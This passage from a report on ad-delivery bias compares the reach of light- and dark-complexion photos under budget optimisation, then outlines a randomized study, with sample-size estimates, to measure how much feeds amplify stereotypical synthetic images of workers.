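| Dark complexion, uncropped | 25% | 15% | 25.6% |
| Dark complexion, cropped | 25% | 2% | 32.1% |

With optimisation on, the two light-complexion photos together took 83% of the budget and reached 1,611 people, more than five times the 301 reached by the two dark-complexion photos. Yet people liked both kinds of photo at almost the same rate. The system may have been optimising for something other than likes, or it may have reacted too quickly to a few early responses. Much of the difference came from a single photo. The campaign was about complexion, not occupations, so it shows that a large difference in reach is possible, but not how large it would be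 for pictures of workers.

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured r for stereotypical synthetic images in an ordinary feed. Researchers could measure it by generating matched pairs of pictures, such as a male and a female developer at the same desk, and posting one from each pair at random with the same caption. They would need many posts because views vary so much. If about two thirds of posts get between a fifth and four and a half times the typical number of views, detecting a multiplier of 1.5 would take about 215 posts of each kind, and detecting one of 1.1 would take about 3,900. A platform could run the same test on its own data and break down views by viewers' age and gender, which outside researchers generally can't do for ordinary posts.
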